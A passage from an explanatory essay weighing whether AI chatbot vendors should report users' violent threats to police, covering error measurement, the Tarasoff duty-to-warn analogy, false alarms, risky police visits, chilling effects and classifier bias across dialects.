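| Conversations flagged | How much private text becomes open to review | No figure |
| Reviews that end in dismissal, a ban or a deeper investigation | Where cases drop out | No figure |
| Referrals by country, agency and type of threat, with the delay after the flag | Whom the vendor reports, and whether it reports in time | One rounded total |
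| Police action: none, a visit, a search, an arrest or a charge | Whether the police found the referrals useful | Links to two news stories |
| Errors of both kinds | Precision and sensitivity | No rates, though it has said it would now refer the Tumbler Ridge account |

Errors are the hardest to count. If the police visit someone and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or there may never have been a plan. A vendor could ask the police what they found during the visit, such as a weapon or a written plan, but the police will not always answer.

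A vendor has two reasonable ways to look for missed cases. It can check the names of people charged with serious attacks against its old flags and bans, as OpenAI did too late in Van Rootselaar's case. It can also have outside experts reread a random sample of the flags its staff dismissed. If they read 3,000 and found no dangerous user, the miss rate would probably be below 1 in 1,000, by the same rule used to test a model with random prompts. There could still be up to 100 misses among 100,000 dismissed flags, so the sample should favour the borderline cases.

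### The case for reporting more

People who want more reporting can point to the eight deaths in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's staff had a warning, some of them understood it, and a phone call would have taken almost no effort. Supporters add that a vendor often knows something nobody else does, because a teenager may tell a chatbot about plans she hides from her parents, teachers and friends.

They also compare vendors with therapists, who in many US states must act on a serious threat. The duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). A student told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, and later killed her. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who recognises, or ought to recognise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. Supporters argue that if confidentiality gives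 way for therapists, it shouldn't hold for a company that never promised any.

The comparison has limits. A therapist has met the patient, is trained to assess risk and can change the treatment or arrange a hospital bed, while a vendor's reviewer has only some text from a stranger. State rules based on *Tarasoff* also tend to require an identifiable victim, while OpenAI's new criteria do not. And a report to the police may not protect the victim. In the original case, the psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go, and nobody warned the woman.

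A stronger reply to the argument from Tumbler Ridge is that it relies on hindsight. In June 2025 her account was one of an unknown number that contained violent fantasies. The reassessment that Solomon requested could show how many other accounts would meet the new criteria, and that number would be better evidence of the drawbacks of a lower threshold than her case is.

### The case for reporting less

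Critics of wider reporting point first to false alarms. Anthropic's own employee doubted the July bomb threat, and the police in South Korea found nothing. Supporters usually reply that a wasted visit does little harm compared with a massacre, and that people who type bomb threats can expect a visit. The man in Oklahoma agreed, but he had made an explicit threat. A lower threshold would mostly add reports about people who had written something vaguer.

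A police visit can also be dangerous. In December 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed Andrew Finch, who was unarmed, at his front door after a hoax caller reported a killing and hostages at his address. Officers who expect an armed suspect may react to a small movement.

An invented example shows how much weight to give the risk of deaths during police visits. Suppose a lower reporting threshold adds 7,200 visits a year, one of them is to someone who would otherwise kill eight people, and that visit has a 25% chance of preventing the killings. The lower threshold then saves two lives a year on average. Deaths during the extra visits would cancel out that benefit if one visit in 3,600 ended in a death. US police kill roughly a thousand people a year in tens of millions of encounters, so the average risk per encounter is far lower than one in 3,600, though it must be higher when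 officers expect a gun. On these numbers, deaths during visits are not a good enough reason to report less. That conclusion would change if the extra visits almost never reached a real attacker.

The other harms are harder to count. People tell chatbots about anger and shame that they have told nobody else, and some might stop if they expected a visit from the police. "You are never truly anonymous", Marceno said after the Florida arrest. If a potential attacker stops too, others lose a chance to notice the danger, and the attacker can move to a local model that no vendor reviews.

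There is some evidence for this effect in therapy. In 2014, the economist Griffin Edwards compared US states and estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn of threats had increased homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients avoided treatment or therapists avoided dangerous patients. This is only one study, and the effects of the laws are hard to separate from other differences between states. A chatbot also isn't a treatment, so losing it as a confidant might do less harm. Still, more reporting could lead to some deaths even if it prevents others.

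Some groups may also be wrongly reported more often than others. Maarten Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that software for detecting offensive language was up to twice as likely to flag tweets in African American English as other tweets. Today's classifiers are different, and human reviewers may correct some of their mistakes, but no vendor has published error rates for threats by dialect or language. People in a mental health crisis are also at risk, because they may write about doing alarming things they don't intend to do. The user behind the July bomb threat, who had insisted they were not in crisis, later told the San Francisco Standard that AI does great damage "to people with neurodivergent profiles".

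The threat of lawsuits will tend to make vendors report too much, unless they also have to publish their false alarms. The families at Tumbler Ridge can name the company that did not report, but someone who gets an unnecessary police visit may never learn which company reported them.

The evidence supports changing which cases get careful review more than it supports greatly increasing police visits. The Tumbler Ridge account needed continued human monitoring after the ban, and perhaps a conversation with police who had the whole record. The July bomb threat needed a phone call that same afternoon, or possibly no call.
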